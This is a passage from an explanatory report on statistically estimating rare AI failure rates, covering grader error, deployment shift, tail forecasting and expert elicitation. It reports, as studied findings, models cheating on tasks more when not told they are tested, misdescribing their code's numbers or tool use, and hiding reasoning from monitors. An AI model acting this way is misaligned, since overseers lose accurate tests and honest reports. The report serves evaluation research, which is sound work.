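Someone has to decide whether each output is right, and for large tests the grader is often another language model. It can make two kinds of mistake. Let f be the share of right outputs that it marks wrong (false positives) and g the share of wrong outputs that it marks right (false negatives). Then:

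observed rate = true rate × (1 − g) + (1 − true rate) × f

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (1 − f − g)

Suppose the grader of the refund test misses 20% of errors and never marks a correct output as incorrect. The observed error rate of 0.6% then corresponds to a true rate of 0.75%. If the grader also marks 0.2% of correct outputs as incorrect, the estimate falls to 0.50%. At a false-positive rate of 0.5% it falls to 0.13%, and at 0.6% it falls to zero. Small false-positive rates have this effect because nearly all the outputs are correct, so a rate of 0.5% would account for about ten of the 12 recorded errors.

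Analysts can apply the same formula to both ends of the interval. With f at 0.2% and g at 20%, the range of 0.31% to 1.05% becomes 0.14% to 1.07%. This calculation still treats f and g as known, although they are usually estimated from small samples too.

Checking for false positives takes little work, because a person only has to recheck the 12 outputs that the grader marked wrong. False negatives are harder to find because they are among the 1,988 outputs that it passed. If a reviewer checks 200 of those and finds no errors, the zero-error bound is still 1.5%, so the passed outputs could contain about 30 errors, more than twice as many as the test recorded.

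Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to review only the answers that their grader, a Google model, had marked wrong. Claude flagged about 3% of these as possibly right. This review couldn't detect wrong answers that the grader had passed.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing whether Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on tasks. The grader at first seemed to be raising false alarms, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded acceptable. But the numbers in those descriptions differed from the ones in its code, so the grader was right. A hasty reviewer would have adjusted the error rate in the wrong direction.

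### Use that differs from the tests

A test measures the error rate only on cases like the ones in it, even if those cases are independent and perfectly graded. The National Academies give three reasons why the data behind a machine-learning system may not match the cases it handles in use: the data may leave out some conditions, come from a simulation, or contain few examples of something that later becomes common. For example, a medical imaging system built on data from a university hospital's patients may do worse at a hospital for military veterans.

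Test data can have the same problems. Suppose the refund agent errs on 0.3% of ordinary requests and 6.3% of unusual ones, and unusual requests make up 5% of the test. Its overall error rate in the test is 0.6%. If unusual requests make up 15% of real use, the rate doubles to 1.2%, which is above the upper end of the interval even though the agent hasn't changed.

Some tests deliberately differ from ordinary use. *Humanity's First Exam* included a question only if at least one model in a panel answered it incorrectly. Astra's 2.2% error rate on the exam is therefore not an estimate of its error rate on everyday questions, which is probably much lower.

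A company with a new product may have no realistic cases to test it on. The obvious source of representative data is a system already in use, but the builders need that data before they can release the system. McGregor and Hostetler (2023) call this the "data paradox" in *Data-Centric Governance*. They recommend starting with realistic substitutes and a narrow release, then expanding what the system does as real cases accumulate. For example, a retailer could begin with refunds under $50 in one country.

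They also want test cases kept away from the people who build the system. Merely choosing the version with the best score can bias the estimate. Suppose a team tests 20 versions on 1,000 cases each, every version has a true error rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. The best version has about a 75% chance of making five errors or fewer, in which case the team would report an error rate of 0.5% or less when the true rate is 1%.

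A company replacing an older system can do better by testing the new one on records of real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. They graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, and forecast how often each would occur after release. For GPT-5.4, they finalised the forecasts before looking at the real rates.

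In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that their typical forecast across several releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and that most were within a factor of two to five. Their largest miss for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and say that changes in what users asked mattered less.

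Both ends of the refund agent's interval are within a factor of two of the observed 0.6%. A forecast could easily be off by more than that for reasons unrelated to sample size. But multiplying the upper end, 1.05%, by a further safety factor would combine two cautious values. A simulation can instead treat the gap between forecast and actual error rates as a separate uncertain parameter, with a spread taken from the company's past forecasts if it has any.

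Simulated use was also much better than a collection of difficult prompts at predicting whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among types whose real rate changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts, which is hardly better than chance. Outsiders without a company's records can use public conversations instead. In OpenAI's trial, estimates from public conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from its own recent data. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

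### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. If the model's behaviour depends on whether it concludes that it is being tested, a larger test of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of its error rate during testing, not of its error rate in deployment.

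A model's measured error rate can depend heavily on whether it is told that it is being tested. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. An analyst who had only the second result would underestimate the first by a factor of almost five. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from one artificial task, and peralice chose the line because it had been the most telling change to the prompt in earlier tests.

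Tests can make models look less safe than they are in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a substantial one, and a false description shifted its results in the opposite direction from a true one. An analyst who raised these six models' tested error rates, on the assumption that models behave better when they recognize a test, would have made the estimates less accurate.

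Analysts need to know how often a model suspects a test and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic has published much more about how often this happens than about how much it changes behaviour. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company's reviewers linked a choice the model made to its awareness of a test. By cheema's reading, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

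One approach is to count only the cases in which the model showed no suspicion that it was being tested, but this may leave few cases. If the model showed suspicion in 96% of 2,000 cases, only 80 would remain. Even if it made no errors in those 80, the upper bound on its error rate would be 3.7%, more than three times the refund agent's pessimistic rate.

The model may also suspect it is being tested but not write this down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning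 without writing it down might well recognise a test without mentioning it.

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, the model labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and almost all of the cases from traditional test collections. Realistic tests are easier to build for a chatbot than for an agent, which may make hundreds of tool calls in a single task, some to outside resources that keep changing. In September 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe.

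## Can tests forecast failures too rare to appear in them?

Even 1,000 tests without an error can't rule out an error rate of 0.3%. So some researchers try to learn more from each test by measuring how close the system came to failing.

Suppose the retailer wants to know how well its refund agent resists messages that try to trick it into refunding something the customer never bought. The retailer expects 10,000 such messages in the first year and has 1,000 examples for testing. It sends each example once, and the agent refuses them all. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same message could get a different answer next time. One message might work once in 100 attempts and another once in a billion, and a single test of each would probably not tell them apart.

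The analysts would learn more by estimating the probability that each message causes a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the message's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If failure means writing a particular text, such as the word "approve", the analysts can calculate the probability directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If failure can take many forms, they have to sample many answers to the same message and count the failures, which takes much more computation.

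### Extending a line

Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast how dangerous the most dangerous prompt will be among far more prompts than they test. They first convert each probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A probability of 0.01% gives a score of −2.22, 1% gives −1.53, 10% gives −0.83 and 50% gives 0.37.

They then take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of m prompts, the usual estimate is that a share i/(m + 1) of all prompts from the same source would score at least as high as the i-th highest. This share is the survival probability, S. A least-squares fit to the ten points gives a straight line:

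log S = a × score + b

The highest of n prompts should have a survival probability of about 1/n. Putting log(1/n) on the left and solving gives the forecast:

forecast score = −(log n + b) / a

The last step converts the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−score)).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many values, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values tends towards one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, log S is close to a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues assume their scores belong to this type. They fit the line to only the ten highest scores because it may not hold for ordinary prompts.

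Suppose the most effective of the retailer's 1,000 messages works 1% of the time, the tenth most effective works 0.01% of the time, and the eight between them lie on the line through these two. Then a is −3.32 and b is −11.98. For 10,000 attempts, log n is 9.21, so the forecast score is −0.83 and the probability is 10%.

| Rarity of the message | Probability that it works | Where the value comes from |
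|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 32% | Forecast |

Written as powers of ten, the probabilities in the table are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻², 10⁻¹ and 10⁻⁰·⁵, so the exponent halves each time the messages become ten times rarer.

With only ten points, one unusual message can change the result a lot. If the most effective message worked 3% of the time instead of 1%, and the other nine stayed the same, one forecast would rise from 10% to 22% and the other from 32% to 55%.

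### Which risk to forecast

The 10% is the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues' term for the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts. It describes a single prompt, so the retailer can't multiply it by 10,000 attempts to get the number of failures.

Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose probability of producing the behaviour exceeds some threshold. At a threshold of 50%, it measures how often a customer will send a message that produces the behaviour more than half the time. On the retailer's line, this is about one message in 540,000.

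Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n prompts once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the retailer's line holds, the average message works about 0.0057% of the time. In 10,000 attempts, the agent would then wrongly approve 0.57 refunds on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 43%. In 100,000 attempts, that chance would be 99.7%. The retailer's own test, with one answer to each of 1,000 messages, had only about a 2% chance of producing a failure. Small probabilities can add up to a high aggregate risk even when no single prompt is very effective.

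### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 prompts on each of 19 topics, all requesting dangerous chemical or biological information. They measured the elicitation probabilities of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the version of each before safety training. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared these forecasts with those from a log-normal distribution fitted to all the scores instead of only the ten highest.

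| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, but 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A minority of very large misses must therefore account for much of the average. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average. Mistaking one in a million for one in a billion matters little to a retailer, but it could matter a great deal if a single failure would be a catastrophe.

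The average error fell by about 0.7 powers of ten when the number of test prompts rose from 100 to 1,000. In forecasts of behaviour frequency, the line had an average error of about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with more than 3 for the log-normal fit. In forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 prompts, the error was 1.3 for the line and 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed answer, although a model can reveal the same information in many wordings. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and looked for a key term anywhere in them. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed 50%. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or shutdown-avoiding answers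 to multiple-choice questions under different setup instructions. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but a model's choice between two options may not match what it would do in real work.

The largest deployment in these experiments was about a thousand times the size of the evaluation set. A company that tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion would have to extrapolate to a deployment a million times the size of its test set. The experiments also drew test and deployment prompts from the same source. Real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model, and Jones and colleagues left such changes for later work.

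### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine where the errors come from. The forecast depends on two assumptions. Log S must remain nearly straight as far as the deployment size, and the evaluation set must contain the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment. They split the forecast's error into parts:

forecast score − actual highest score = noise + curvature − missing inputs

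There is also a remainder, which is small for some distributions but not for others.

The noise depends on which prompts happen to be in the two sets. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from its scale. It usually makes forecasts too high, because the standard estimate of rarity tends to treat the top scores as more common than they are. With 44 evaluation prompts and 891 deployment prompts, the average forecast on a perfectly straight tail would be right for a deployment 2.7 times as large. An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, calls this bias "safety-favorable". But Schwarzer and Niekum warn against relying on it as a safety margin, because its size varies with the shape of the tail and the number of prompts.

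Curvature makes the forecast too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as prompts become rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

Inputs missing from the test always bias the forecast downwards. Suppose one manipulation attempt in 5,000 imitates a message from the retailer's own payment system, and this trick works 90% of the time. The retailer's 1,000 test messages have an 82% chance of not including it, but 10,000 real attempts would include two on average. If the test missed the trick, the retailer would forecast a highest probability of 10% instead of 90%. A better formula wouldn't help, because the scores of ordinary messages may carry no information about the trick.

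Schwarzer and Niekum took messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and that are marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, it was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model, with no clear trend from small models to large ones. This was a hard test because there were only 44 evaluation prompts. But in one case with 250 prompts, the highest probability in the deployment set was 3.2%, about 60 times the forecast of about 0.05%. They chose this case to illustrate a large error, so it isn't typical.

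The direction of the error also varies. In another experiment, the researchers scored one small model on a similar measure and kept the deployment set ten times the size of the evaluation set. On average, the forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. An analyst therefore can't correct for the error by always adding or subtracting the same amount.

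### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the formula. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the deployment set's highest scores, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. This straightens or compresses the tail, so the ten highest scores in a small test better predict the highest scores in deployment.

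Such training can backfire because a model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers' main method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a prompt's risk score.

They tried it on a small language model instructed never to reveal a password. The training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords, while ordinary training to lower the risk reduced that error less than 6-fold. But in a simple maze game with traps, both kinds of training reduced the error about equally, by factors of 14 and 15.

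The method had more trouble with the toxic prompts. In the first runs, the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and gave better forecasts on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which means the typical error shrank by a factor of about 1.8.

All the trained language models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems. A model could also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply if the score covers only the first word. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from both the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. A company that trained its system this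 way would still need to repeat its other tests, because the training would change the model.

### Estimating a rare output directly

The line forecasts risk across prompts, but it needs a good estimate of the probability for each prompt. Getting that estimate by sampling can take a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

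Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, an established statistical method. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often. They sample from this version and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it:

estimated probability = average of (harmful × probability under original model / probability under unsafe version)

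Here "harmful" is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. If 40% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 10,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.4 / 10,000, or one in 25,000. Sampling the original model directly would take 25,000 answers on average to produce one harmful answer.

In their tests, this method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The reduction in answers depends on how closely the unsafe version's failures resemble the original's. If the unsafe version almost never fails in the way the original would, most estimates will be too low and an occasional one will be far too high.

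Angell and colleagues also found that the wording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 19%. An evaluation set with only one wording of each request could therefore miss most of the risk.

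They used their estimates to predict the chance that at least one of n new prompts would exceed a threshold. If a share F of the evaluation prompts is at or below the threshold, this chance is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1% of evaluation prompts exceed it, 200 new prompts have an 87% chance of including at least one that does. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. They divided 7,725 rephrased requests at random, so most deployment prompts probably had close variants in the evaluation set. The formula also can't forecast failures that are absent from the evaluation set, because if no prompt there exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the predicted chance is zero.

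Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model, but they blend it with the original in different proportions. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request and extend the trend to the original model. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original's share increases. If a blend with 60% of the original complies 10% of the time and one with 70% complies 1% of the time, extending the line gives a rate of 0.001% for the original model.

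Their figure of 30 times fewer samples comes from a test of sorting requests, which is narrower than a test of how accurately the method estimates that rate. They took requests that the model had refused 100 times and sorted them into those it would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts and those it wouldn't. Their method did this as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. They tested it on one model with 4 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the straight line may not hold elsewhere.

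A reader of their post described a case in which the method would fail. In it, the unsafe version insults people with one word, while the original model mostly uses another. Mixing in more of the unsafe version makes only the first word more common, so a forecast from the trend leaves out the second. In the reader's example, the original uses the first word once in a million replies and the second once in 100,000, so its true rate of insults would be 11 times the forecast.

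Another approach samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need an unsafe version. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers, copy the partial answers that look likely to turn harmful, drop some of the others and adjust the weights to compensate. Suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 1%, and two look dangerous. The method might replace those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 2%, or 0.04% each. If five of the copies turn out harmful and no other answers do, the estimated chance of a harmful answer is 0.2%.

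Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average even if the computer picks the promising answers badly, although poor choices make it less precise. Analysts can also reuse the samples if they later change their definition of a harmful answer. The version that picks answers by internal signals and Angell and colleagues' method both require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model from a supplier may be unable to use either.

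### From a forecast to a loss

For its pessimistic scenario, the retailer could start with its forecast of 0.57 wrongly approved refunds in 10,000 attempts. If each costs the maximum of $1,000 and staff catch none, the expected loss is $570. But this is a central estimate, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts of aggregate risk were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. If the retailer's forecast were too low by that factor, the loss would be $11,400. The upper bound from 1,000 tests without a failure is 30 wrong refunds in the same 10,000 attempts, or a loss of $30,000. Both calculations depend on test messages resembling real ones, but only the forecast also depends on a straight tail. Unless the retailer has a record of accurate forecasts for similar systems, $30,000 is the safer pessimistic figure.

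Better sampling would improve the probabilities in the forecast, but it wouldn't add any missing kinds of message. The choice of method also depends on which errors do more harm. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared ways of estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small language models. Some methods often returned zero because they found no failures. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their own method often did best. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, a method that tended to overestimate could do better. That bias would suit a pessimistic scenario but distort the central one.

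The worst-query forecast is more useful for a worst-case scenario. Suppose someone finds the message that works 10% of the time and posts it online, and 5,000 people copy it before the retailer notices. The agent would approve about 500 false claims, costing the retailer $500,000. The forecast supplies the 10%, but the retailer has to estimate the number of copies from other evidence, such as how quickly past tricks have spread. The success rate could also rise above 10%, because people could improve the message after each refusal. The retailer could search for such improvements itself before release. Jones and colleagues warn that this kind of search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others that matter. If the retailer finds a message that works, it knows the scenario is possible, but not how likely a customer is to find that message.

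## Where do the numbers come from when the system has no record of failures?

Testing more messages won't show the retailer how many people would copy a trick that works, or how long a faulty update would run before anyone noticed. Analysts estimate these numbers by asking people who know the work, or they use figures from a comparable system that has a record of failures.

### Three numbers from an expert

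PERT, the US Navy's scheduling project, turned an engineer's optimistic time (a), most likely time (m) and pessimistic time (b) into a mean and a standard deviation:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

standard deviation = (b − a) / 6

Suppose the retailer's head of operations thinks staff would most likely notice a faulty update after two days, but that it could take anywhere from one day to nine. The mean delay is (1 + 4 × 2 + 9) / 6, or 3 days, and the standard deviation is (9 − 1) / 6, or about 1.3 days. A faulty update costs the retailer about $548,000 a day, so the average loss is $1.64 million, compared with $1.1 million for the most likely delay.

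The formulas assume a beta distribution, a curve with a single peak at m that stops dead at a and b. Two parameters set its shape:

α = 1 + 4 × (m − a) / (b − a)

β = 1 + 4 × (b − m) / (b − a)

Here they are 1.5 and 4.5, which gives a curve that rises quickly to a peak at two days and then falls slowly towards nine. Under this curve, more than 40% of faulty updates would last longer than three days. The retailer's worst-case scenario assumed exactly three days, which is the average duration according to its own expert's estimate.

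*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses the same curve for quantities that have no natural limits. It cites research showing that experts asked for a central value tend to give the most likely one, and that they estimate it more accurately than an average. The formula suits this because it takes the most likely value as an input and calculates the mean from it.

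The 4 in the formulas is a convention. *Evaluating marginal likelihood approximations of dose-response relationship models* (2024), a paper on risk assessment, describes a version in which the analyst can replace the 4 with another number, and smaller numbers make the curve flatter. With a 2, the mean delay rises from 3 days to 3.5. With a number close to zero, every delay between one and nine days is about equally likely and the mean is 5. The analysts can't determine which number to use from what the head of operations said.

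### What the ends of the range mean

The standard deviation formula divides by 6 because nearly all of a bell curve lies within three standard deviations of its centre, so it treats the expert's range as covering almost every case. But someone who answers "nine days at worst" may be thinking of the worst case in twenty, or the worst they remember. The next table converts the same range of one to nine days under three readings of such an answer, using a bell curve for simplicity.

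| Share of cases the range covers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 99.7% | 1.3 days |
| 90% | 2.4 days |
| 60% | 4.8 days |

Asking for percentiles removes the ambiguity. In an example from *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017), a facilitator asked a translator how long he would need, on average, to translate a page into Arabic. The translator gave 30 minutes as the 5th percentile and 40 as the 95th. The facilitator fitted a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 3 minutes and asked whether its 1st and 99th percentiles, 28 and 42 minutes, looked right. The translator agreed that they did. If the facilitator had put 30, 35 and 40 into the PERT formula instead, the standard deviation would have been 1.7 minutes, a little more than half as large.

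The percentile should also be easy to picture. *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020) asked experts for a 95th percentile, on the assumption that they would find it easier to imagine "most" patients than a small proportion.

Even with clear definitions, people's ranges are usually too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. Roughly four in ten answers fell outside, when only one in fifty should have. Feedback helped, but the ranges were still too narrow. If the head of operations is as overconfident as those students, the last row of the table is the realistic one.

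Specialists may do better in their own field, but for AI there is little data to check their estimates against. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 specialists. They describe expert judgement as useful but prone to bias, and say experts struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data to calibrate on. The retailer has records of old software faults, so it could ask the head of operations to give 90% ranges for the delays in 20 of them without seeing the records, then count how many true delays fall inside. If only 12 do, the "90%" ranges cover about 60% of cases, and the analysts should widen the range for the new system.

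### Several experts, several parameters

An analyst could skip the parameters and ask experts to estimate the total loss. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that analysts would then lose sight of where the risk comes from. Estimating each parameter separately also makes disagreements easier to see.

Suppose one expert thinks a fraudulent message has a 1% chance of fooling the refund agent and a 10% chance of then getting past staff. Another says 10% and 50%. Multiplying each expert's estimates gives 0.1% and 5%, which average 2.55%. If the analysts average each parameter first, they get 5.5% × 30%, or 1.65%, and the 50-fold difference between the experts is hidden. Barrett and colleagues avoid this by choosing one expert at random for each run of their simulation and taking every parameter from that person. If an expert is pessimistic about both steps,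 those estimates stay together, and the results show the full spread of opinion.

### Borrowing from a comparable system

A company often has years of records for the people or machines that an AI system will replace. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, uses such records to make a lookalike distribution, one borrowed from a comparable process because the AI has too little data of its own. The analyst splits the work into stages and gives each stage a distribution based on its record. Where AI takes over a stage, the analyst adjusts the borrowed distribution and mixes in a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

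F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_borrowed(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

F(t) is the probability that the delay or loss is at most t. The analyst then links the stages, so that problems in one can spread to the next, and simulates the whole process thousands of times with no AI, with some AI and with AI throughout.

Perrier links the stages with a copula and a Markov chain. A copula is a function that joins several distributions without changing the shape of any of them. It can be used, for example, to model a bad forecast and a slow day in the warehouse that tend to occur together. A Markov chain moves the process between states such as "operational", "minor failure" and "major failure" with set probabilities, which AI can change.

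The guess for ε can easily outweigh all the figures taken from the record. In the retailer's central scenario, ordinary errors cost $150,000 a year. If a faulty update costs $1.64 million and has a one in 10,000 chance of starting on any day, it adds about $60,000 a year on average. If the chance is one in 1,000, it adds about $600,000.

As results from the AI arrive, Perrier's method refits the distribution and tests whether it still matches. One suggested check is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the assumed cumulative curve and the observed one. This test is weak at detecting rare extreme failures, which matter most. Mixing in 2% of extreme failures can move the curve by at most two percentage points, and a gap that small becomes significant only after about 4,600 observations. The retailer would do better to count extreme failures separately and put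 an upper bound on their rate.

The retailer also has to decide what counts as comparable. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, argue that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. They therefore estimate losses for each combination of customer, task and recorded actions, and only for agents with a defined role and limited permissions. Insurers have no claim histories for AI agents yet, so Xu and colleagues used simulated customers, 1,000 real records of coding agents at work and 10,037 past incidents. On the simulated customers, charging everyone the same price for the same product gave an average pricing error of $17,700 per task, and their method cut it to $569. They wrote the rules that generated the simulated losses, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy on real claims. But it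 does show how far a supplier's average failure cost across all its customers could mislead the retailer.

### Checking a borrowed distribution

Perrier illustrates the method with an invented logistics company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. The outcome is a total that stands for cost or time. These are the results with the copula:

| | Mean | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall |
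|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| AI for picking only | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| AI at all three stages | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |

With AI at every stage, value at risk falls by more than a quarter, but expected shortfall rises by a quarter. A director who saw only value at risk would think full automation was the safest choice.

Any such conclusion depends on the example's parameters, and one of them looks wrong. The AI forecaster's ordinary error follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. About 2% of the time, an "extreme" error from a lognormal distribution with parameters 1 and 0.8 replaces it. These extreme errors have a mean of exp(1 + 0.8² / 2), or 3.74, which is less than the average size of an ordinary error (about 8, ignoring its sign), although Perrier describes them as large compared with the ordinary errors.

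If a computer draws one ordinary error and one "extreme" error, the ordinary one is larger about 73% of the time. Only 1% of the extreme errors exceed 17.5, compared with 8% of the ordinary ones, so the mixture does not give the forecaster the dangerous tail it was supposed to. Lognormal parameters are easy to misjudge because they describe the logarithm of a quantity. Raising the first parameter from 1 to 4 would give a typical extreme error of about 55.

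The totals also have no clear unit, because they add forecast errors, which are percentages, to picking and delivery times. The three stages without AI have means of 0, 10 and about 3.1, which add up to close to the 12.97 in the table. The simulation therefore seems to add forecast errors with their signs, so that an error of −30 cancels 30 units of delay, but a real company could lose money by forecasting either too much demand or too little.

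The published means also suggest where the high expected shortfall comes from. With AI at all three stages, ordinary outcomes and the mild forecasting "extremes" account for about 10.3 of the mean of 11.83, so rare failures in picking and delivery would have to account for the other 1.5. Nearly all of that seems to come from delivery, because the mean for AI picking alone is no higher than its ordinary outcomes would produce. If delivery failures also have a 2% chance, they must average nearly 80 units, compared with 2.4 for an ordinary delivery. The main finding depends on the size of these delivery failures, but Perrier gives no parameters for them, so a reader can't judge whether 80 is sensible.

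In the Markov chain version, full AI is worse on every measure. Value at risk rises from 91.44 to 166.60, expected shortfall rises from 129.83 to 210.77, and even the mean goes up. The two versions use different inputs as well as different links, so the sizes of their results aren't comparable, but a company that ran only one version could reach the opposite conclusion about value at risk from a company that ran only the other.

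Perrier presents this as a toy example, and its faults don't discredit the method, but they show what to check before using a borrowed distribution. An analyst should draw a few hundred values from the "extreme" part, compare them with ordinary ones, and ask someone who knows the work whether the extreme values look like disasters. This check takes minutes and would have caught the forecasting error.

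### Pricing events that have never happened

Borrowing numbers from comparable systems doesn't work when the event hasn't happened to them either. American insurers faced this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US government now shares the largest terrorism losses with them through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. In the programme's annual data call, the Treasury describes an invented attack and asks insurers how much it would cost them.

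*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) opens with one of these scenarios, in which a car bomb containing radioactive caesium-137 explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specifies the amount of explosive, the wind and the area of contamination. The losses to be estimated are those from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. With this much detail, an insurer can look up which of its customers are inside the area, which it couldn't do if the scenario were only "a radioactive attack on a large city".

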